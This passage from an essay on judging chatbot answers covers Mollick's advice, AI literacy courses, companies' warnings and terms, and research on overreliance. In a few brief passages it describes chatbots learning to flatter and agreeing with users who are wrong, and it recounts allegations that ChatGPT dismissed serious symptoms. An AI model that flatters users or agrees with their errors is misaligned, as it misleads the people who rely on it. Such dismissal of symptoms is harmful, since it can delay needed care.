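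He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that AI is now "a superhuman researcher" and had also caught errors he had missed, both in his writing and in the sources he was citing. His experience is good evidence for using AI as an additional checker, but much weaker evidence for dropping the human checker, because he always kept one.

### Free models for recipes, the strongest for medicine

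Every few months, Mollick also writes a guide to choosing an AI. In the July 2026 edition, on One Useful Thing, he recommends models according to the stakes. He considers the default free models good enough for a recipe, a letter or a low-stakes question. For a second opinion on a medical or legal concern, for example, he tells readers to use the most advanced model they can get, which at the time meant Claude Opus, Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol's thinking level set to "High" or above. His reason is that these models make fewer errors and score much higher on ability tests in complex fields.

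The evidence supports him on the difference between models, since Sol beat the free default, Luna, on HealthBench Professional. But Sol scored only 54.0, so it still had much room for improvement. Paying for a stronger model makes a right answer more likely, but it doesn't make an error less harmful.

Mollick's phrase "second opinion" implies that the reader already has a first one from somewhere else. Many people will have only the chatbot's, and the guide doesn't tell them when they also need a doctor or a lawyer. It also doesn't tell a patient what to do when the chatbot contradicts the doctor. The patient could start by asking for the evidence behind each view, since the disagreement at least shows that one of them needs checking.

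The advice also depends on readers recognizing high stakes before they ask. Asking for a recipe is low-stakes for most people, but not for someone cooking for a child with a nut allergy.

Guides that name models soon go out of date. In July, Mollick advised against using Google's Gemini as a main system, chiefly because Google had no leading model and nothing close to Codex or Claude Code, the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. He warned that this could change quickly, and by autumn Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. The best model for long tasks may not be the best for factual questions, so a reader who wants a single recommendation has to know which use it is for.

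Mollick recommends that people using agents leave the default approval settings on until they trust the system and understand its mistakes. This advice to build trust through supervised use is more cautious than the advice in the wizards essay and easier to follow.

### Conjurers and the jagged frontier

Mollick (2026), in *Co-Existence*, organizes his advice around the "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it doesn't. On the book's website, he asks readers to picture a map where tasks that are harder for people lie further from the center, and a wall encloses the tasks AI can do. The wall would be a smooth circle if the same tasks were hard for AI and people, but it juts in and out. His examples of tasks inside the wall are winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad and drafting a legal brief as good as an expensive attorney's. His examples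 outside it are reliably counting the objects in a picture, staying consistent through a long conversation, and knowing when to say "I don't know".

This picture is a better guide to checking AI outputs than any that compares AI to a person. It shows readers that a system able to write a brilliant legal brief may still fail to count the chairs in a photograph. Lee and See would call trust that varies by task in this way "specific." Mollick adds that nobody can tell readers which tasks AI will handle well in their own work, so they have to learn this themselves.

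To draw the map, readers need tasks whose answers they already know or can look up, and they need to correct it regularly. Mollick turned in his draft in April 2026, six months before publication, and at least one of his examples may already be out of date for some models. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon usually avoided giving a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one, but Claude Fable 5.1 avoided this much less often.

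*Co-Existence* also adds a third way of working with AI to the two in the earlier book. A "centaur" divides the work with the AI, and a "cyborg" blends their work with the AI's so closely that it is hard to tell who did what. A "conjurer" summons agents, assigns them work and evaluates the results. Mollick writes that the older ways keep a person in the loop, "but you can only be in so many loops at once". He considers conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that it brings new risks because people lose control over how the AI gets its results.

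That limit on attention is also the main danger of conjuring. Someone supervising five agents has several tasks competing for their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in that situation. Each additional agent gives the person more results to evaluate in the same amount of time.

One reader, Arnold (2026), applies the scheme to her own work in *Mollick's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*. In her summary, a centaur checks the AI's part, a cyborg stays actively involved throughout, and a conjurer evaluates the finished product. She then assigns tasks to these modes. She would never let AI do the first reading or coding of interview-style research data, because she needs to know the material herself. Once she knows it, she might use AI to help refine the codes. She hands the week's circulars over to AI completely and gets back a briefing.

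Because she reads the interviews first, she can see when an AI's category misrepresents them. She doesn't read the circulars themselves, so she wouldn't know if the briefing left out a deadline. Whether that matters depends on what the circulars contain, and occasionally checking the originals would show how often the briefing leaves something out.

*Co-Existence* also changes who is likely to be wrong when the reader and the AI disagree. In the intern analogy, the user is the expert and the AI makes the mistakes. But when Mollick planned to call his October post "28 months on the exponential", the AI pointed out that it had been 30 months. Dismissing that correction as an intern's error would have been underreliance. A reader who has learned to correct the AI also needs to learn when to accept its corrections, and can settle a case like this one by checking a calendar.

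### Whether the picture changes what people do

Mollick's books assume that people who understand AI better will use it better, but convenience can override that understanding, as Mollick himself points out. *AI's ability to write for us* (Mollick, 2024), an extract from *Co-Intelligence*, predicts that every major office program will have a button that drafts the user's work, and that people facing a blank page will press it because starting with something is much easier than starting with nothing. People can use such a draft without trusting it.

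Skitka's flight simulation also gives reason for doubt, because the students were suitably sceptical of their automated aid and still relied on it too much. But Skitka didn't vary how the students pictured the aid, so the experiment can't show whether calling a chatbot an intern instead of a wizard would make people check it more.

So's book *The Collision: What AI Does to Us* starts from a human weakness, the instinct to save mental effort. The book was still forthcoming when MIT Sloan reported So's argument that more capable AI amplifies this instinct by making people want to use AI for as many tasks as possible. In So's view, people should preserve their own abilities so that they can recognize when a tool is wrong or missing something, and act when it fails.

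Mollick shares the worry. His publisher, Penguin Random House (2026), promises that *Co-Existence* will help readers avoid becoming too dependent on "systems designed to persuade and imitate". But their advice can conflict in practice. Provisional trust allows a user to accept work she can't check if it seems useful enough. In So's view, she should be reluctant to lose the ability to check it, even if she has to keep doing some tasks that AI could do faster. An accountant who still prepares a few accounts by hand each year spends extra time, but she is more likely to notice when an automated set looks wrong.

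## What do AI courses teach about judging an answer?

A course can warn students about a chatbot's mistakes, as a book can, but it can also give them answers to judge and then test how well they did. That practice may matter more than the warning, since a warning wasn't enough for the students in Skitka's flight simulation.

### Anthropic's four skills

Anthropic's *AI Fluency* is a free 12-lesson course that takes three to four hours and suits complete beginners. Professors Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork developed its framework in 2023 and 2024. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) divides working with AI into four competencies. Delegation is deciding whether, when and how to use AI for a piece of work. Description is telling the AI what to produce, how to produce it and how to behave. Discernment is judging what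 the AI returns. Diligence is taking responsibility for the work, which includes telling people that AI helped and checking the result before sharing it.

For example, the treasurer of a tennis club might do the accounts herself and let a chatbot draft the text of the annual report (Delegation). She gives the chatbot last year's report as an example (Description), compares every figure in the draft with the bank statements (Discernment), and tells the members how she used AI (Diligence).

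The same skills apply in three modes. In automation, the AI carries out a specific instruction. In augmentation, a person and the AI work back and forth on something. In agency, the person sets up the AI to act independently, perhaps with other people or other AI systems. Someone who has set an agent to answer customers' emails may see only the complaints, so they would need to test the agent beforehand and sample its work afterwards. The course's main exercise in Discernment gives no practice in such testing or sampling, because it takes place in an ordinary chat where the person sees every reply.

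### Three answers on a familiar subject

Anthropic has a 20-minute lesson on Discernment, which it splits into three parts. Product Discernment means judging whether the output is accurate, appropriate, coherent and relevant. Process Discernment means judging how the AI reached that output, including checking for errors of logic and lapses of attention. Performance Discernment means judging how the AI behaved during the conversation, such as whether its style suited the user.

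Only Product Discernment tests accuracy directly. A learner usually has to judge the process from the AI's own explanation, which can be logical but start from a false fact. Good behavior is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Learners consider whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, responded well to feedback, but a chatbot can do that by agreeing with a user who is wrong, a tendency researchers call "sycophancy".

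In the exercise, learners pick a subject they know well and ask Claude for three explanations of one part of it. A photographer might ask about depth of field. They decide which explanation is most accurate, look for factual errors and gaps in the reasoning, and consider whether the tone helps. They then tell Claude what was wrong with the weakest explanation and work with Claude to improve it. Finally, they discuss with Claude how someone without their expertise might struggle to judge the same answers.

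Letting learners work on their own subject is a good idea because they can recognize mistakes without looking anything up, but they may not encounter any. If 5% of Claude's explanations contained a major error, roughly the rate OpenAI found for GPT-5 Thinking's responses in 2025, a learner who asked for three would have about a 14% chance of seeing one. Learners who saw no major error might reasonably conclude that Claude is good on their subject, but they might also conclude, with less reason, that they are good at catching its errors.

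The exercise also covers the subjects where people need the least help. The photographer can judge an answer about lenses, but she is more likely to ask about her taxes. Anthropic raises this problem as a discussion question, and it is a serious one for the course's audience. In September 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 129 people who had registered for its AI Fluency courses. Among the 62 who named something that made checking hard, the most common reason was a lack of expertise, ahead of time pressure, which Anthropic had expected to come first. One learner watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's advice.

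About half of the 129 people interviewed described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the course's effect, because Anthropic sent the invitations in the registration email and some people may have been interviewed before taking a lesson. Most had also been using AI daily for at least six months.

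The interviews suggest why practice on wrong answers would help. Anthropic collected 18 detailed accounts of errors that people had missed at first, and half of the people who gave them said the experience had changed how they work. Some now have Claude quote its source before giving any analysis, and others approve each step of a long task rather than only the end result. A course could give learners that experience with a planted error, before a real one causes harm.

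### Refining an answer and vouching for it

The course pairs Description with Discernment in a loop. Learners take a project they chose earlier, describe what they want, judge the reply, then adjust the description and try again. This works well for fixing an answer that is too long, too vague or aimed at the wrong reader. It helps less with accuracy, because a learner has to suspect that a date is wrong before asking Claude to correct it.

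Anthropic (2026) used the framework to analyze 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January, and found that users built on earlier replies in 85.7% of them. In those conversations, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as in the others. When Claude produced a document or code, for example, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. They may have tested the work elsewhere, which Anthropic couldn't see.

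These figures describe Claude users in general, not people who took the course. They also leave out much of what the course teaches, because 13 of the framework's 24 behaviors, including being honest about AI's role, happen outside the chat. A user who checks Claude's references in a library would look the same in this data as one who never checks them.

Under Diligence, Anthropic tells learners that they are responsible for "verifying and vouching for" whatever they use or share, and that the amount of checking and disclosure needed depends on the setting. Learners then write a "diligence statement" for their project, saying which AI they used, what it did and how they reviewed its work. The sample statement includes an assurance that all AI-generated content "underwent thorough review and evaluation".

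Having to sign such a statement could make people more careful, especially if they have to list the steps they took. But learners draft it with Claude's help in six minutes, and the model's wording would fit a project that nobody had checked. A specific claim such as "I compared all 12 figures with the published accounts" would be more useful than a promise of thorough review, because a reader could repeat the check. Anthropic's own *AI Diligence Statement* for the course discloses that Claude 3.7 helped with the structure, exercises and drafting.

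### Explaining why models err

Knowing why models make mistakes helps learners see where to look for them. Anthropic lists four limitations in the course: models don't know about anything after their training ends unless they can look it up, they hallucinate, they can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and they have trouble with complex reasoning. The warning about complex reasoning is the most out of date, much like the old one about arithmetic.

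According to the description of Anthropic's short video *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a model's knowledge is solid on topics that come up often and thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". This fits Kalai and colleagues' proof about rare facts. It is also more practical, because learners can use it to decide which sentence in an otherwise good answer to check first.

Another of the company's videos, *Can you trust what AI tells you?*, compares trust to a dial. People accept a doctor's advice to eat carrots without question but want a second opinion before surgery. Anthropic now teaches this as a general rule, "verify in proportion to the stakes", because it expects such mindsets to outlast advice about particular features.

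The rule is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out how likely the answer is to be right. A model may well get a minor official's birthday wrong, but the stakes are low. It will almost certainly get the emergency phone number right, even though the stakes are high. A learner needs both videos to tell these cases apart.

*Modern‑day oracles or bullshit machines?* (2025) offers a more sceptical explanation. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach at the University of Washington, wrote this free online course of 18 lessons, each five to ten minutes long. In the first, *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, readers complete a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home, with the last word missing. Most people choose "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West then explain that developers also train models on which answers people prefer. Because people like agreement and praise, models learn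 to flatter.

Bergstrom and West dislike the word "hallucination", which they think makes the machine sound human and excuses its mistakes. They prefer "bullshit" in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. Their word has the advantage of not making errors sound like rare lapses, since the same process produces both true and false sentences. But it fits some current models poorly, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which often declines to answer.

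The lesson also warns readers against thinking that language models can reason logically. A student who took this literally in 2026 would reject a lot of correct work, a form of underreliance. The authors expected some of their claims to become outdated, and they record revisions in a public *Changelog*, which says that even their core principles may prove misguided.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the course platform Coursera, gives a simpler test in his 2023 course Generative AI for Everyone. He suggests asking whether a fresh college graduate could do the task with only the instructions in the prompt. The test is easy to remember and reminds people to supply context. But as a guide to reliability, it doesn't account for the jagged frontier, and neither did Mollick's intern analogy.

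### Going looking for mistakes

Bergstrom and West show learners more wrong answers than Anthropic's main course does. Their guide for instructors, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, suggests that students ask a chatbot for quotations by famous people and try to trace the originals. When Bergstrom and West asked ChatGPT for left-wing critiques of Western civilization, it invented a line about neoliberalism and attributed it to Noam Chomsky. Students can also look for false statements in Google's AI summaries, or ask a chatbot the same question several times and compare the replies.

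The guide also introduces lateral reading, which means judging a web page by finding out who wrote, published and paid for it rather than by studying the page itself. Students discuss what happens to this method when a search engine shows an AI summary instead of links to its sources. A reader has to find the source of each claim in a chatbot's answer before using lateral reading.

Hunting for errors has its own drawback, because students remember the errors they find and forget how long it took to find them. Suppose 30 students ask ten questions each and get six false answers. The class will spend the hour talking about those six, though the chatbot got 98% of the questions right. Students who recorded every attempt would learn the error rate as well as what errors look like. Bergstrom and West do include exercises that show the chatbot's strengths. In one, students compete with ChatGPT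 to work out where a street photograph was taken, and the two report that it beat them badly almost every time.

They also discuss "Gell-Mann amnesia", the novelist Michael Crichton's name for noticing errors in a newspaper story on a subject you know, then believing the next story on one you don't. This idea would make a good follow-up to Anthropic's exercise. A photographer who finds a mistake about lenses should ask whether the tax advice she accepted yesterday might also be wrong.

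Anthropic's companion course, *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, comes closer to giving learners practice with errors. It covers how models predict text, what their knowledge includes, how much text they can process at once and how well they follow instructions, with a "Try it out" exercise on each. According to Stanford University IT's listing, learners finish the course able to identify the property that caused a real AI failure and choose a fix. This is useful, but in such a task the learner already knows that something went wrong, while a lawyer reading a fluent brief first has to notice that one of its cases may not exist.

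### The courses compared

| Course | Audience | Length and enrolment | Errors it explains | Checks it teaches | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI Fluency | Anyone, including beginners | 3–4 hours; 7,061 enrolled on Coursera, not counting Anthropic's own site | Hallucination, outdated knowledge, limits on text length and reasoning | Judge the output, the reasoning and the AI's behavior; verify before sharing | Real answers on a familiar subject, which may contain no errors |
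| Anthropic, AI Capabilities and Limitations | Beginners | About 3.5 hours | Text prediction, thin knowledge, limited memory, loose instruction-following | Identify the cause of a failure and choose a fix | Known failures |
| Google's *AI Essentials* | Beginners who want to use AI at work | 5–10 hours; over 900,000 enrolled by early 2025 | Mainly bias | Identify bias and possible harms | Hands-on projects |
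| OpenAI, AI Foundations | People who use AI at work | 60–75 minutes | AI basics | Review outputs | The learner's own work |
| Bergstrom and West | First-year college and high school students | 18 lessons of 5–10 minutes | Text prediction, training that rewards agreement | Trace quotations, read laterally, repeat the question | Hunts for real errors, in the instructor guide |

Google's AI Essentials has by far the largest published enrolment. Class Central's *Boost Your AI Confidence with Google’s Course* reports that the course, released in April 2024, drew more learners in its first months than all of that year's new courses on edX, FutureLearn and Swayam combined. Judging by their titles, none of its five modules is about checking an answer. The closest is *Use AI Responsibly*, an hour-long module with 350,100 enrolments of its own. It has four videos on bias and harm, three videos and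 two readings on security and privacy, and a review with a test. Google's 2025 summary of the module also mentioned "inaccuracies". A chatbot's answer can be wrong even if it is unbiased and reveals no private information.

Google advertises the course with a graduate who says AI saves her more than 20 hours a week, so she doesn't need to hire a personal assistant. The figure doesn't show how much of that time she would need to spend checking the AI's work.

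OpenAI's free Academy teaches office workers and software developers very different ways to check AI outputs. Office workers learn to "review outputs" in AI Foundations and to set checkpoints for agents in a later course. Software developers can take a 70-minute course on building representative sets of test cases, diagnosing failures and preventing drops in quality. That method would suit many office workers too. Someone who uses ChatGPT to sort customer complaints could sort 50 by hand, compare the results and estimate how often ChatGPT gets them wrong.

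### What the final tests measure

OpenAI awards a badge to learners who finish a course and score at least 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions, drawn from a bank of 50. People who fail can try again with a new selection. On a ten-question test, a learner who knows 70% of the material would have about a 38% chance of passing on the first attempt and about a 76% chance within three. The badge is therefore modest evidence that a learner even knows the advice, and OpenAI states that it isn't a certification.

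A learner can correctly answer that chatbots sometimes invent references and still fail to notice an invented one. OpenAI describes its tests only as a check of understanding. Anthropic's course also ends with an assessment and a certificate. In an optional activity, learners rate themselves as "novice", "developing" or "confident" in each competency, but these ratings don't show whether they would catch an error.

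A test of error detection would give learners a set of answers, some wrong, and have them decide which to accept. It would need to score wrong answers rejected and right answers accepted separately, because a learner who rejected everything would catch every error. It would also need to include subjects the learner doesn't know and allow time to look things up. Such a test is harder to write than a quiz, and it would need new wrong answers as models stopped making the old mistakes.

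Learners' ratings don't show whether a course made them better at spotting false answers, because people can enjoy a course and find it useful without getting any better at that. On Coursera, 97% of learners liked Google's hour of instruction on responsible use, and 83% of reviewers gave Anthropic's course five stars.

### What governments ask for

Governments have begun to promote AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI systems and judge their output. The European Union's AI Act went furthest. From February 2025, Article 4 required companies that develop or use AI systems to take steps to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, taking into account what the staff already know and how they will use the system. The European Commission said companies didn't have to measure what employees had learned. In November 2025, it proposed replacing this requirement with a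 duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy training.

In February 2026, the US Department of Labor published a voluntary AI literacy framework for training programs. Evaluating AI outputs is one of its five content areas, so a program that follows the framework would have to teach checking as a separate topic. Google's module titles don't list it separately.

In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for primary and secondary schools. One of its competences is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output. This is close to the definition of good reliance used in experiments, but it adds "revise", which is useful for answers that are partly right. Teachers can also observe this skill. The OECD plans to assess 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA survey, which could produce better evidence than any of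 the companies' quizzes if students have to judge actual outputs.

### Courses from the companies that sell the chatbots

Critics could object that companies use these courses to teach people to use their products. OpenAI's course list supports this. Of its 14 Academy courses, 13 focus on an OpenAI product, and learners need a ChatGPT account to start any of them. Microsoft's Career Essentials in Generative AI, a 2023 video series made with LinkedIn, included a course on Microsoft's chatbot. Teaching people to use a product isn't harmful in itself, and advice about where to find ChatGPT's sources has to mention ChatGPT, but a company has less reason to teach people when not to use its product.

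Bergstrom and West direct students to a paper in the *Journal of Marketing* that makes the conflict of interest clearer. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* concludes that explaining AI may make it less appealing, so an "aura of magic" could help companies win users. The two professors do not sell a chatbot, and they describe their course as partly a "why-not-to course".

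Anthropic can partly answer concerns about its influence on the course. Dakan and Feller (2025) note in *About this course* that Ireland's Higher Education Authority helped fund the work and that both their institutions had already used the framework in teaching. Learners can do the exercises with any chatbot, and Stanford University IT describes the course as vendor-neutral in its *AI Fluency* listing. Delegation also includes deciding whether to use AI at all. Still, learners make that decision in a conversation with Claude, and they also discuss with Claude why its errors are hard to see.

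Teachers can change this, because the course's license lets anyone copy and adapt the material for noncommercial purposes if they credit the authors and share the result on the same terms. Tufts University's guidance already turns Discernment into specific checks, such as verifying statistics and dates and looking for invented quotations and studies. A teacher could go further and replace the three live answers in Anthropic's exercise with three prepared ones, at least one of them wrong.

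## What do AI companies tell their own users?

Everyone who opens a chatbot sees at least one sentence of advice from the company behind it, without having to sign up for a course. In 2025, the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google put similar lines under Claude and Gemini. Microsoft (2026) says in a note about its chatbot, Copilot, that it also reminds users in the interface that Copilot can make mistakes.

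The companies give longer but inconsistent advice in their help pages, terms of service and advertising. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft told users in its terms that Copilot was only for entertainment, and a week later told them on its website that Copilot could help with medical decisions.

### The notice and the help page

ChatGPT shows the same warning under its text box whether someone asks for the capital of Peru or the dose of a drug. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said after the release of GPT-5 that OpenAI would keep telling people to double-check until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", according to Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*. By that standard, falling short in one domain is enough to keep the warning on every answer, so users can't tell from it how reliable ChatGPT is on their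 own question.

OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is much more useful. It lists typical errors, such as wrong dates, invented quotations and references to sources that don't exist. It warns that a confident answer may be wrong, and that ChatGPT can't reliably recognize whether it wrote a piece of text, which is important for teachers checking essays. OpenAI recommends using ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source", always verifying quotations and data, and opening the cited links. The page gives no error rates, though OpenAI has published several elsewhere.

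Anthropic's shorter equivalent page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, warns that Claude may be out of date or produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact. It tells users to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice" and to read the pages Claude cites, since Claude's summaries may leave out important context.

Anthropic gives software developers more practical help than it gives ordinary users. In *Reduce hallucinations*, it recommends telling Claude it can say "I don't know", which it says can drastically reduce false information, and having Claude base its answers on direct quotations. Anyone can type these instructions into a chat, but Anthropic's help page for ordinary users doesn't mention them.

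### What users agree to

The terms of service are stricter. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate an answer for accuracy before using or sharing it, and not to treat it as their only source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any output or action "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025) ask people to check information before they decide or act.

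All three companies also limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. Microsoft's limit comes from its general Services Agreement, as captured in September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Company | Limit on what it will pay | Limit for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
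| Anthropic | The past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $20 |

These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for users in Europe.

Anthropic's contractual rule is the hardest to follow, because someone who independently confirmed everything Claude wrote would often save no time by using it. On its help page, the company asks for careful scrutiny only of high-stakes advice, and in its course it teaches people to verify in proportion to the stakes. Few users are likely to follow the contract's rule, and the course's advice is better.

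The rule makes even less sense for an agent's actions, which Anthropic's terms also cover. If a user checks an email's accuracy after Claude has sent it, the recipient may already have read it, so the useful check is to approve the email before Claude sends it.

The same terms do include one unusually good warning, that an answer may contain serious errors even if its "level of detail or specificity" makes it look accurate. Given what Steyvers and colleagues found about longer explanations, this warning would be worth putting next to the text box, where more people would read it.

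In its terms, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. This wording caused a public argument in April 2026. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reported that the company called the language outdated. That may explain where the phrase came from, but Microsoft had kept it when it rewrote the terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler".

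Microsoft's terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that businesses pay $30 a month for, unless a particular app states otherwise, so some of the criticism went too far. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the clause with that product's price. It is fairer to contrast the clause with Microsoft's consumer advertising.

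### Selling health advice

Microsoft published *Copilot for health* (2025) a week after those terms took effect. It promoted Copilot as a companion for "smarter medical decisions" and told people to use AI as an "unbiased source of clinically validated health content". It promised that all the information came from major health systems, academic institutions and peer-reviewed journals. Microsoft had warned in the terms that Copilot's sources might not be reliable, relevant or accurate.

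In the promotion, Microsoft did tell readers not to use AI for diagnosis and to consult a professional before making any medical decision. Someone who follows this advice can still use Copilot to understand a test result or prepare questions for a doctor. But in the terms, Microsoft told users not to rely on Copilot for important advice, and it is hard to see how someone could follow those terms while relying on it as clinically validated.

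In March 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Health, a separate product for health questions. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) wrote that their work would lead to "medical superintelligence", combining a general physician's breadth with a specialist's depth. They promised clinical evaluations before releasing features based on it. The announcement ends with a statement that Copilot Health is not intended to diagnose or treat disease.

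In *About Copilot Health*, Microsoft invites people to ask what their symptoms might mean, but says the product is not for diagnosis. That distinction is difficult for a patient to apply. A person with chest pain who reads that it is probably a strained muscle has received something very close to a diagnosis. The help page does clearly tell people to ask a qualified professional if Copilot Health contradicts their healthcare provider. Mollick's guide lacks this instruction, though it doesn't help people who haven't seen a provider yet.

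In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It described the new product as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments, but "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI released the feature to adults in the United States on July 23, 2026, and let them connect their medical records to it.

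The day before, a former pastor named Scott Winters had sued OpenAI and asked a California court to stop the service until an independent audit showed it was safe. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported the timing, and CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026) described the complaint. Winters alleges that in 2025 he received answers from an older model that dismissed his dizziness and sharp swings in blood pressure. He says he delayed treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. OpenAI denies the claims, and its spokesman said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not replace medical care.

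If the allegations are true, the case shows a weakness in any notice that asks people to check important information. Users have to decide what is important, and a chatbot's answer can affect that decision. Someone who believes his symptoms are minor has less reason to check whether they are.

Google made a commercial for the 2025 Super Bowl in which Gemini wrote a description of Gouda for a Wisconsin cheese shop. The description claimed that Gouda accounted for 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. Small print in the commercial said the text wasn't intended to be factual. A Google executive defended the figure by saying it appeared on several websites, but the company removed it from the commercial. If Google's team could miss a false figure in its own advertisement, a shopkeeper could easily miss one too.

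### What a notice is for

A notice can inform users, but companies also have legal reasons to display one. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about possible errors, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. The journalist had also quickly found out that it was false. The ruling doesn't show that the warnings would have stopped a more trusting reader from believing the claim.

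A business agreement published by the reseller Carahsoft requires Anthropic's customers to notify their own users that factual statements need independent checking. An employee may therefore see a warning in an office chatbot because the employer agreed to display one, even if nobody there has examined how the chatbot fails at that employee's work. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

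The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A company can meet this rule with a line that identifies the chatbot as AI. The rule doesn't require companies to say how often the chatbot is wrong.

These legal purposes favor a short, general warning that covers every possible error. Users need to know which tasks fail, how often, and how to check them. Microsoft's note on Copilot provides some of this detail, including that the chatbot performed best in English when it was released and that agents need extra care when their actions are irreversible. But Microsoft gives no accuracy figure, and it defines good performance as working "as users expect", reasoning that two people can disagree about how useful the same answer is. That is true of a poem or a holiday plan, but a drug dose is right or wrong whatever the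 user expects. A false answer would meet Microsoft's definition if the user believed it.

Since error rates vary so much between tasks, a company could give three or four examples on its help page instead of one overall rate. These might be the error rates for everyday questions with search, obscure facts without search, and summaries of a long document. The company would have to update them with each new model.

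### Do warnings change what people do?

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), published before ChatGPT existed, studied people who made decisions with help from a machine learning model. Participants relied on the model more when the data was unlike its training data, even though models often do worse on such data. Making participants aware that the model's performance might differ on unfamiliar data reduced their overreliance, but letting them explore charts of the data and the model's performance didn't seem to help. The successful warning described a particular condition under which the model might fail, which the line under a chatbot's text box doesn't do.

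Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a more general reminder in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school entrance test or asked them to estimate quantities in images. Participants answered before and after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice, while others saw advice with the uncertain parts highlighted or advice that didn't state its answer directly. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting its advice.

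A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. The invented user from the first table accepted 85 of 90 right answers and six of ten wrong ones. Suppose a warning makes them reject a tenth of the answers they would have accepted. On average, they now avoid 0.6 wrong answers but lose 8.5 right ones. If they go without the answers they reject, the warning helps only when a wrong answer does more than 14 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for drug doses, but it isn't for recipes. A warning is much more useful if people respond by looking things up, so it is least useful where they can't.

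*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), by Nahar, Seo and colleagues, is more encouraging. They showed 419 people answers that were true, slightly false or badly false, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at recognizing false answers and didn't significantly reduce how accurate they thought the true ones were. However, the researchers asked participants to rate accuracy, which chatbot users rarely do in everyday use.

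A warning may have less effect in a conversation. Metzger and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, had 594 people interact with a mock chatbot. Telling them beforehand that it might give false information didn't change how much they trusted it, but an authoritative writing style increased their trust. The study measured trust and persuasion, not whether people caught errors, but it suggests that companies could affect trust more by changing how their chatbots write than by rewording the notice underneath.

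A 2025 experiment on authorship labels, a different kind of notice, had a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive or accurate people found the message. The AI label described the author as an expert model and didn't mention errors, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy warnings.

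Stronger wording might help. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), Willison argued that new users would understand "ChatGPT will lie to you" better than an explanation of hallucination. He was probably right that it is easier to remember, but he did not test his argument. A warning that suited the models of 2023 would also now lead people to reject many correct answers.

### A notice that never changes

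Participants in these experiments saw a warning in a single session, but someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day sees its notice about 3,650 times a year, usually below an answer that is fine. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation.

The best evidence on how people respond to repeated warnings comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day work week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became much less likely to heed warnings about privacy permissions, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

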